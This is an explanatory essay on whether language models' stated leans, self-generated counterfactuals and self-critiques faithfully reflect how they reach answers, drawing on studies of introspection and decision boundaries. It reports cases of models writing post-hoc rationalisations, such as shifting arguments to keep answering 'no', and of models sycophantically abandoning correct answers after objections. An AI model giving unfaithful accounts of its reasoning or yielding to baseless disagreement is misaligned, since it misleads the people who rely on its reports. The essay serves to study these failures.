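# Asking Language Models for Their Initial Lean, What Would Change It, and a Critique of Their Draft: What the Answers Show

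## The three prompts and the three things their answers might show

People often ask a large language model, a neural network that generates text, about its own answers. They ask which way it leans before it has worked through a question, what would change its answer, and what is wrong with a draft it has just written. It is natural to read its fluent, first-person replies as descriptions of the reasoning behind the answer, and researchers can test whether they are accurate.

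*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case that suits all three prompts. A model reads the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) of 135 mmHg, and judges him to be at high risk of heart disease. Before the model gave that judgement, a clinician could have asked, "Before you work through this, do you lean towards high risk or low risk, and how sure are you?" The reply would be the model's initial lean. After the judgement, the clinician could ask, "What would have to be different about this patient for you to say low risk?" In the paper's sample reply, the model would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110 mmHg. This is a self-generated counterfactual, a changed version of the input that, by the model's own account, would have led to a different answer. If the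 model has written up its assessment, the clinician could paste it back and add, "Here is your draft. What is wrong with it? Fix what you find." The reply is a self-critique. Self-Refine and Constitutional AI, two well-known methods for improving what models write, use the same request.

### How a reply comes about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses everything in its context, which is the conversation so far, including its own earlier output, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step.

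The same is true when the question is about the model itself. If the clinician asks why the patient is at high risk, the context holds the patient's record, the words "high risk" and the new question, and the model generates text that fits all of them. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls the production of an explanation "simply another execution of the language model". The model saved no list of reasons when it made the judgement, so it has none to look up. But its earlier answer is in the context, and a case for low risk would fit poorly after the words "high risk".

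Asking for the judgement and the reasons in one message does not solve this problem. Sarkar accepts that the request for reasons can then affect the answer, perhaps for the better, but holds that the explanation is no better grounded. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also warn that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. The clinician would then be reading the reasons for a judgement that the model might not have made without the request for reasons.

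The three prompts differ in what the context already contains. When a model is asked for its initial lean, it has no earlier answer to defend, but the lean it states becomes part of the context for everything that follows. When asked what would change that lean, the model is guessing at the result of a run it hasn't carried out, such as the same patient's case with a pressure of 110. A request for a critique presupposes a fault, so the model is likely to name one whether or not the draft has one.

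Sarkar's title makes a stronger claim than his argument, which is that an explanation cannot reflect the process behind an answer *if* no information about that process is accessible when the model writes the explanation. Some of that information is accessible. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. At each layer, it derives two more sets from them, called keys and values, which the model can use when processing later tokens. So while the model writes its explanation, it can draw on numbers it computed when it read "135 mmHg" and when it produced "high risk", as well as on the words themselves. Those numbers may contain information about what determined the judgement, but experiments are needed to find out whether an explanation uses them.

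Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that such traces can reach a model's answers. They took the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and added a vector representing a concept, such as death or music, to its activations while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words in the context were the same either way, so the model could detect the injection only from the stored numbers. With a plain prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also contained a document on how a transformer can carry such information forward, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. But on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

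So a model can have access to its internal states, and the wording of the prompt can determine whether its answers show this. That doesn't yet answer the clinician's question, because a concept added by an experimenter is much easier to detect than whatever process weighs a patient's blood pressure against their age.

### Three readings of a reply

The clinician can treat a reply as a way to get a better answer, as a prediction of what the model will do, or as a description of what caused the answer. People switch between these readings without noticing, but each needs different evidence. In the heart-disease case, any one of them can be right while the other two are wrong.

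Suppose a model criticizes its draft for ignoring cholesterol, then revises it to ask for a cholesterol test before settling on a level of risk. The revision is a better answer, and a doctor could confirm this by comparing the two drafts. But the critique may contain nothing true about why the model first called the risk high, and the model may leave cholesterol out again with the next patient.

Suppose the model replies that it applied a standard ten-year risk formula and would have said low risk at a pressure of 110. To check the prediction, the clinician starts a new conversation, where the model cannot see its earlier answer or explanation, and enters the same record with 110 in place of 135. Mayne and colleagues insist on this step because the original answer could bias the new one if the model could still see it. They call a counterfactual valid if it passes the test and minimal if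 it changes no more than it has to. If the new answer is "low risk", the prediction was right, and the change shows that the answer depends on the pressure. It doesn't show how the network used the number. The network may have used no formula, only something close to a comparison with 120, which would give the same two answers. "High risk" may also have been the wrong answer for this man.

The description of causes can also be accurate when the prediction and the judgement are both wrong. Suppose the reply is that blood pressure decided the answer and that a reading of 130 would have meant low risk. If blood pressure did decide it, the model has named the cause correctly. But 130 may still produce "high risk" in a fresh context, because the model has misplaced the point at which its answer changes. The judgement may also be medically unsound. Herrewijnen and colleagues note more generally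 that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that accurately reflects how the model reached it.

Even researchers' vocabulary can obscure these distinctions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence for the predictive reading. Inferring faithfulness from it, as the title suggests, needs a further argument, because a false account of method can still point to the right answers, as the imaginary risk formula shows.

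### Faithfulness, plausibility and privileged access

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what determined the model's answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two apart. They described a hypothetical system that explains each answer by highlighting the input words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

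So neither satisfied users nor good results can establish that an explanation is faithful. Reading the explanation carefully can't either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that persuades a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Even if a cardiologist finds the account of the 60-year-old convincing, that shows only that it is reasonable cardiology, not that it describes how the model reached its answer.

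Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They proposed asking how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs. That seems right, and it means a single striking failure is only weak evidence about how faithful that kind of explanation is in general.

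A post-hoc rationalisation is an unfaithful justification, written for an answer already settled on, that leaves out or misstates what settled it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found examples in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no, as it did in 198 of 200 runs. When they swapped the two places, the same reasoning should have led to yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example they print, it no longer used the hemispheres and instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

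Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest a pull towards "no" that appears in neither argument. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded question might bring up different facts, which might lead to a different answer without any rationalising. They think the regularity of the pattern counts against this explanation, but they do not claim to have settled whether the facts lead to the answer or the answer leads to the choice of facts. The pattern was also uncommon in some of the models they tested, occurring in 0.04% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The example does establish that reasoning written *before* an answer can also be a rationalisation.

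The last term, privileged access, comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour. For a language model, privileged access means having information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) explain why a correct self-report is not enough to show introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the sleeper can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Their definition of introspection therefore requires a process more reliable than any a third party could run with no more computation.

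By this standard, the clinician's case is a weak test of privileged access. If the model explains its judgement by the man's age and blood pressure, it may well be right, but any doctor who saw the record and the judgement would have guessed the same. An explanation can be faithful without privileged access when the real causes are obvious. A stronger test would be a case where something odd swayed the answer, such as the order of the fields in the record, and the model reported it when outsiders did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

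### Where the ideas come from

Explaining a decision by what would have changed it is older than chatbots. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions under European data protection law. In their example, a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They define such an explanation as a statement that a system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score *p′* if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what philosophers call the closest possible world. The applicant can use the explanation to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time, without learning how the algorithm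 works internally. Wachter and colleagues saw this as the attraction, because the explanation describes only how the decision depends on outside facts.

Asking a chatbot for a counterfactual differs from that proposal. Usually, as Mayne and colleagues describe it for text, an algorithm alters the input and reruns the model until the output flips, so any counterfactual it finds has already been tested. A counterfactual that the model writes itself is worded the same way, but it is only a claim about what the test would show.

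The critique prompt resembles an instruction tested in social psychology. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on biased judgement, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. These results bear only on whether the critique prompt improves answers. Participants didn't have to know why they had been biased to become less so, and a model's critique could likewise improve a draft without any insight into how the model produced it.

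*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence on whether people know the causes of their own choices. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually all said no.

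Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation apply a theory of what usually causes such choices, rather than consult a memory of how they chose. Knit and weave are good reasons for liking stockings, so people give those reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The subjects rated her and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed at the effects from one-line descriptions. The two sets of estimates were nearly the same, with correlations between .77 and .99 depending on the rating. For ratings of intelligence, where common sense is a good guide, the subjects' estimates correlated .94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses .98. For ratings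 of how much they liked her, the subjects' estimates correlated −.31 with the true effects.

People were sometimes right about themselves, but no more accurate than strangers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that correct reports prove self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than observers' judgments. Song and colleagues set much the same requirement for models, but also consider how much computation each method uses.

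That test applies to language models as well as people, and so does the warning that a confident, sensible reason may come from general knowledge of what tends to cause such judgements. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing has plenty of that knowledge, so it could cite age and blood pressure without any access to its own processing.

The human results do not show that this is what happens inside a model, or that nothing better is possible. They are disputed even for humans. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, and a later reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs that subjects had some access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might miss the effect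 of position and still report correctly that they compared the pairs from left to right. Similarly, a model might overlook a bias and still give a fair account of the steps it took.

Experimenters can also test a model in ways that Nisbett and Wilson could not test shoppers. They can give the model the same choice again, with the options reordered and no memory of the first trial, and they can record its activations while it chooses.

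## How stating a lean first affects what the model says next

Asking a model for its initial lean measures that lean but also changes the conversation. If the clinician asks which way the model leans on the 60-year-old man and it replies "high risk", those words stay in the context while it writes the full assessment. If the assessment also concludes "high risk", the lean may have predicted that result or helped produce it, and the clinician can't tell which from the conversation alone.

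An experiment can test how stating a lean first affects a model's next answer if it hides the first answer from the model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment.

### The first answer, shown or hidden

In the main task, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second message, the experimenters told it that another language model, the adviser, had answered the same question, and asked for a final answer. The model could still see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the rest the experimenters had replaced it with "xx". The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was only "xx", which gave no information. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, equal to chance, to 100%. Because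 the adviser was fictional, the experimenters could combine these factors freely, and they asked the model every question in all 36 combinations.

They also measured the model's confidence without adding a statement of confidence to the conversation. To do this, they read the probabilities that the network assigned to "a" and "b" when it answered. They then rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on 40,000 other questions as closely as possible, so that answers at 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time.

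Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. The comparison is cleanest without advice, because the second message then adds no new information about the city. In that condition, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high. With the answer hidden, its average confidence was almost exactly right. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without advice, changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it.

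Copying doesn't explain the bias. The experimenters asked Gemma to pick the even number from a pair. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was visible.

The effect of a first answer seems to depend on whose answer the model takes it to be. When the second message attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). But that message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is itself a reason to discount the answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Wang and Koch showed each model a position it had not taken and described it as the previous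 answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. Models generally moved further towards the position when it was labelled as their own.

### How much disagreement should count

Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. Either B is correct and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, or A is correct and the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. Confidence in B should therefore fall to

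0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63.

For a starting confidence *c* and an adviser of accuracy *r*, the general formula is *c*(1 − *r*) / [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*]. The result stays above one half as long as *c* is greater than *r*, so an ideal reasoner gives up its answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the reasoner's starting confidence.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reduced its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the amount the formula gives. The ratio was 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. In the example, confidence in B should drop by 17 points. At Gemma 3 12B's ratio, it would drop by about 43 points to 0.37, and the model would switch to A when it should have stayed with B. Agreement had roughly the right effect on Gemma 3 12B, at 1.10 times the ideal.

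The points at which Gemma 3 12B gave up hidden answers show the same excess:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row shows the oddest result. Advice from a coin toss overturned most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence, even though such advice contains no information.

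Seeing its first answer raises a model's confidence in that answer, while disagreement separately lowers it by too much. When both are present, the two effects partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was shown. Gemma 3 27B's confidence came within a point of the ideal when its answer was shown, but only because the two errors offset each other. In GPT-4o, disagreement had a much stronger effect than seeing the first answer. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o gave up 83.8% of its visible answers, hardly fewer than the 87.9% it gave up when they were hidden.

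For the clinician, this means that a model may stand by "high risk" through a long conversation and then drop it at the first "I'd have said low". Neither reaction says much about the patient. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it, and that training on human approval may have made models too deferential to objections. They didn't test either idea. They do argue that deference can't be the whole story, since a merely deferential model should also overweight agreement. (Whether models yield in the same way to criticism they write themselves is a question for the evidence on self-critique.)

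### Newer models and reasoning models

Kumaran and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. It changed its answer in 42.6% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 18.1% when it was shown, so the extra reasoning did not remove the bias.

Later studies with other designs mostly agree. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models faced a majority that disagreed with them. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Seeing the earlier answer made three of the four models give in less often, but it made the fourth, a Llama model, give in more often.

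The effect also extends to questions the model has not yet answered. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. Armstrong measured this difference as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No".

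Across 22 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, most of the effect depended on a single direction in the activations. When Armstrong removed that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction left most of it. The network's response to that direction varied much more. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the response. So a lean on the man's heart risk might tilt the answer to a later question about treatment, though not necessarily the way the clinician would expect.

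Can a stated lean be useful, then? It can if the first judgement was sound and the next message is mistaken. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five Gemini models write a private list of their main claims, with the supporting checks and a confidence for each, before they read a user's complaint. The models also received a rule for when to stand by the list. In one test, the user complained about reports and calculations that were in fact correct:

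| Procedure | Correct drafts the models spoiled |
|---|---|
| No list | 54.7% |
| List written after the complaint | 45.3% |
| List written before the complaint | 12.0% |

The timing accounted for most of the difference, which fits the earlier finding that models overreact to disagreement. The models still responded to valid criticism, fixing 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the list and 24 without it. But the strongest of the five, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had no room to improve on this task, since it spoiled none of its 15 correct drafts without the list and one with it. The list did help it review code, where a bare complaint made it reverse about one in ten of its correct judgements and the list prevented this.

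Writing down a lean early also makes mistakes harder to correct. Bui found that smaller Gemini models often began financial questions with a wrong calculation, and that keeping it after a helpful hint reduced their accuracy. A confidence score alone also doesn't seem to protect an answer the way a list of checked claims does. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asked models for a confidence score with each answer, then tried to talk them out of the answer. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the models resisted persuasion less than when they weren't asked for a score.

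### Reasons before the answer

A clinician who wants to avoid an early commitment could ask for the reasons before the answer, but that order changes the answer too. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, tested this in a simulated survey on affordable housing. Three open-weight models answered as American renters or homeowners of a given party, and said how much they would support a development an eighth of a mile away and another two miles away. Each prompt had three versions, asking for the choice alone, the choice and then a brief explanation, or the explanation and then the choice.

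| Model | Choices that differed from the choice-only version when the explanation came after | Choices that differed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column is a control, because an explanation written after the choice cannot have affected it. The request for an explanation could still have affected the choice, and so could chance, since each version was a separate random run. Compared with this control, writing the reasons first made a large difference for Gemma and Qwen and a smaller one for Phi, whose choices were unstable anyway.

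Explaining before choosing lowered average support by 0.36 points on a four-point scale for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen, while Phi's changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out. Explanations written first also mentioned distance more often, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of the explanations caused the new choices, so it is unclear whether writing about distance made the models less willing to accept a nearby development.

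The experiment has no correct answers, so it can't show which order is better. But its results mean that an initial lean and an answer given after written reasons measure different things. If the model first leans towards "high risk" and then answers "low risk" after writing out its reasons, the change doesn't necessarily mean the lean was mistaken.

### Measuring a lean with less contamination

The simplest precaution is to measure the lean in one set of conversations and obtain the full assessment in another. The clinician opens a new conversation, enters the patient's record, asks only for "high risk" or "low risk", and closes the conversation. They repeat this many times because each reply is a random draw. GPT-4o, for example, switched to the other latitude 35.2% of the time when it was given no new information and its first answer was hidden.

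Token probabilities are not available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Wang and Koch estimated its lean from 20 separate replies per dilemma. If 16 of the 20 replies are "high risk", the best estimate is 80%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to about 90%.

When a model gives several estimates in one reply, it writes each with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one estimate, it answered 2%. Asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, which look more like one judgement with a margin around it than five judgements. In a separate experiment on probability problems, asking for a weight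 with each of several candidate answers increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the candidates alone.

The order of the options also needs to vary, with the clinician writing "high risk or low risk" in half of the conversations and "low risk or high risk" in the other half. Armstrong similarly listed "Yes" and "No" in both orders and averaged the results. The order of whole questions can matter just as much. In the housing survey, Cai and colleagues measured how much more a nearby development put off owners than renters. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference was 0.24 points, but asking about the nearby site first rather than second shifted the gap by 0.37.

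If a developer makes token probabilities available, the clinician can use one run instead of many. The clinician adds up the probabilities of every way of starting each answer, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and compares the totals. Totals of 0.8 for "high" and 0.2 for "low" show the same lean as a very large number of replies would, without the sampling error. This works less well for reasoning models. They write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final word doesn't reflect most of the uncertainty in that reasoning.

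To find out whether asking for the lean affects the assessment, the clinician needs to run the full assessment repeatedly in fresh contexts, asking for the lean first in only half of the runs. If "high risk" is more common in those runs, asking for the lean has changed the result.

When the clinician asks the other question, "how sure are you?", the model's reply may be a better guide to whether it will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later the models saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran scored how well stated confidence and token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In four models without extended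 reasoning, stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68 and token probabilities 0.62 to 0.80. Across eight models, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than at predicting whether the answer was correct.

A model's stated confidence predicts whether it will withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. A noisy estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern if the model withheld answers whenever its confidence fell below some threshold. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing whatever stated confidence had in common with token probabilities. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness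 in four reasoning models, although their token probabilities were too limited a measure for the same test. So "90% sure" is better evidence that the model will keep saying "high risk" than that the man is at high risk.

### What a measured lean is evidence of

With these precautions, the clinician has measured how often this model, given this record and this wording, answers "high risk" before writing anything else. That frequency can change with the wording. When Wang and Koch reworded their dilemmas in two ways, a model's most likely position on the seven-point scale stayed the same across all three versions in only 50% to 75% of cases, although the broad ranking of the dilemmas barely changed.

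A lean that matches the final answer did not necessarily cause it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' direct answers with the answers they reached through a full chain of thought, and found that the reasoning often ended in the same error. Both answers may come from the same tendency. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reviews related evidence, including studies where a planted answer biased the written reasoning towards it and studies where probes detected the answer in the model's activations before the reasoning began.

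A stated lean doesn't show that the model had settled on anything before it was asked, and sticking to the lean afterwards is no evidence that it had. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model was told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Its later answers were spread across the ten, as if it had made no choice until it had to name one. When the context already contained a particular choice, labelled as secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once the model had named an option, its later preference followed that option in about 99% of cases. The test does not prove that models cannot hold a hidden choice.

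The lean also comes without a reason. If 16 of 20 conversations end in "high risk", the clinician still doesn't know whether the man's age, his blood pressure or the layout of the record led to that answer. To find out, they have to change the record and see whether the answer changes.

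## Testing what the model says would change its answer

A record with only four entries can have nearly 2,000 versions. Rather than change it one value at a time, the clinician can save time by asking the model, "What would have to be different for you to say low risk?" and then testing its reply.

### The test and its measures

The test has three steps:

1. Enter the patient's record and ask for a judgement.
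2. Ask the model to change the record so that it would give the other answer.
3. Enter the changed record in a new conversation and ask for a judgement again.

Over a set of *N* records, validity is the share of counterfactuals that pass, meaning that the answer flips:

validity = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*′) = *y*′]

Here *x*′ is the changed version of a record *x*, *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer to it in a fresh context, and *y*′ is the answer that the change should produce. The bracket is 1 if *f*(*x*′) matches *y*′ and 0 otherwise.

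To judge whether a change is minimal, researchers also need a measure of how far apart two records are. Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions over all *p* features, including the unchanged ones:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*p*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for records at opposite extremes on every feature. Let *m* be the closest record to *x* that gets the other answer from the model. This is the minimal counterfactual. Excess distance is how much further the model went than it needed to:

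excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *m*)

Only valid counterfactuals have an excess distance. An invalid one counts as a failure, no matter how much it missed by.

In Mayne and colleagues' heart-disease data, each patient has an age from 30 to 80, a sex, a systolic pressure from 110 to 180 and a total cholesterol from 150 to 300 mg/dL. The pressures go up in steps of 10, so the 60-year-old man's pressure of 135 has to become 140. Suppose, for illustration, that his cholesterol is 240, and that the model behaves as if it adds his age, his pressure and half his cholesterol, then answers "high risk" if the total is above 307. His total is 60 + 140 + 120 = 320, so it answers "high risk". If the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have meant low risk, it has changed one of the four features, by 30 out of a possible 70. The distance is therefore (1/4) × (30/70) ≈ 0.107.

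| Change to the record (all figures illustrative) | Total | Answer in a fresh context | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from 140 to 130 | 310 | High risk | 0.036 | None (invalid) |
| Cholesterol from 240 to 210 | 305 | Low risk | 0.050 | 0 |
| Pressure from 140 to 110 | 290 | Low risk | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| A woman of 30 with pressure 110 and cholesterol 150 | 215 | Low risk | 0.657 | 0.607 |

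The second row is the minimal counterfactual, because no closer record brings the total down to 307. So the model's reply of 110 is correct, but a smaller change to a different feature would have been enough. Knowing this requires the model's answers to all the nearby records.

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

To get those answers, Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets, each containing every combination of its features. The first contains the 1,936 patients. The second contains 1,920 people described by age and education, and the model judges whether each person's income is above or below $50,000. The third contains 1,600 houses, and the model judges whether each is worth more or less than $1,500,000. They asked seven models, from Gemma 2 27B to OpenAI's o3, to judge every record, and could then look up the result of any change a model proposed. The test compares a model only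 with itself, so it didn't matter whether the judgements were right about real incomes or hearts.

They asked for counterfactuals in two ways. One prompt allowed any change that would flip the answer. The other requested the smallest such change, explained Gower's distance, and told the model to land just across its decision boundary, the line between the records it answers one way and those it answers the other way. These are the averages over the seven models:

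| Dataset | Validity, any change | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.14% | 36.30% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

When any change was allowed, the models nearly always flipped their answer, but on two datasets they overshot the boundary by more than a third of the full span of the data. When asked for the smallest change, they usually proposed one too small to flip the answer. The few changes that worked were very close to minimal, partly because they came from records already near the boundary, where almost any small change is enough. Averaged over models and datasets, the models found an exact minimal counterfactual 2.89% of the time when any change was allowed and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest. No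 model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

o3 shows how a model can get perfect validity without knowing much about itself. With any change allowed, its counterfactuals were valid 100% of the time on all three datasets. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1,500,000, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On heart disease, 34% of its answers were the record with every value at its maximum or every value at its minimum. Anyone could guess what o3 would say about such a house, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could guess what sways people's judgements.

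Shifting decision boundaries alone probably don't explain the models' failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and put every version to Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. This test covered only one model on one dataset.

Poor arithmetic can't be the main explanation either, at least for the reasoning models. When given a house and four alternatives, o3 picked the closest by Gower's distance in all 1,000 trials, and the two DeepSeek-R1 models did so in over 98%. The models without extended reasoning did so in only 58% to 72%, so poor arithmetic may help explain their results.

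Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices. The traces covered what makes houses expensive and often referred to the boundary of some outside model, but never addressed what DeepSeek-R1 itself would answer. The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan that told it to predict its own answer to at least five candidates before choosing one. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the predictions were often wrong. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation, and they leave open whether different training would help. The newest of the seven models, o3, dates from April 2025.

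### When the first answer stays in the conversation

A clinician in a hurry might ask about the changed version in the same conversation instead of starting a new one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured what difference this makes. It tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, asking about the changed version both in a fresh context and with the earlier conversation still visible.

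The effect was largest on school mathematics problems, where the model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a given number, between 1 and 10 higher than before. In one example, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, then come 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and gummy worms double the total, which makes 16 pounds. Asked to make the answer 25, a Llama model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer is then 22, and in a fresh context the model answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

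In the main runs, the models always chose the most likely next token, and a plain prompt asked for the rewrite. In a fresh context, no model gave the intended answer to more than 13% of these rewritten problems. With the conversation visible, the models gave it for 17% to 86% of them. The problems were the same, so the rise most likely came from the model being able to see the number it had been aiming for and repeat it.

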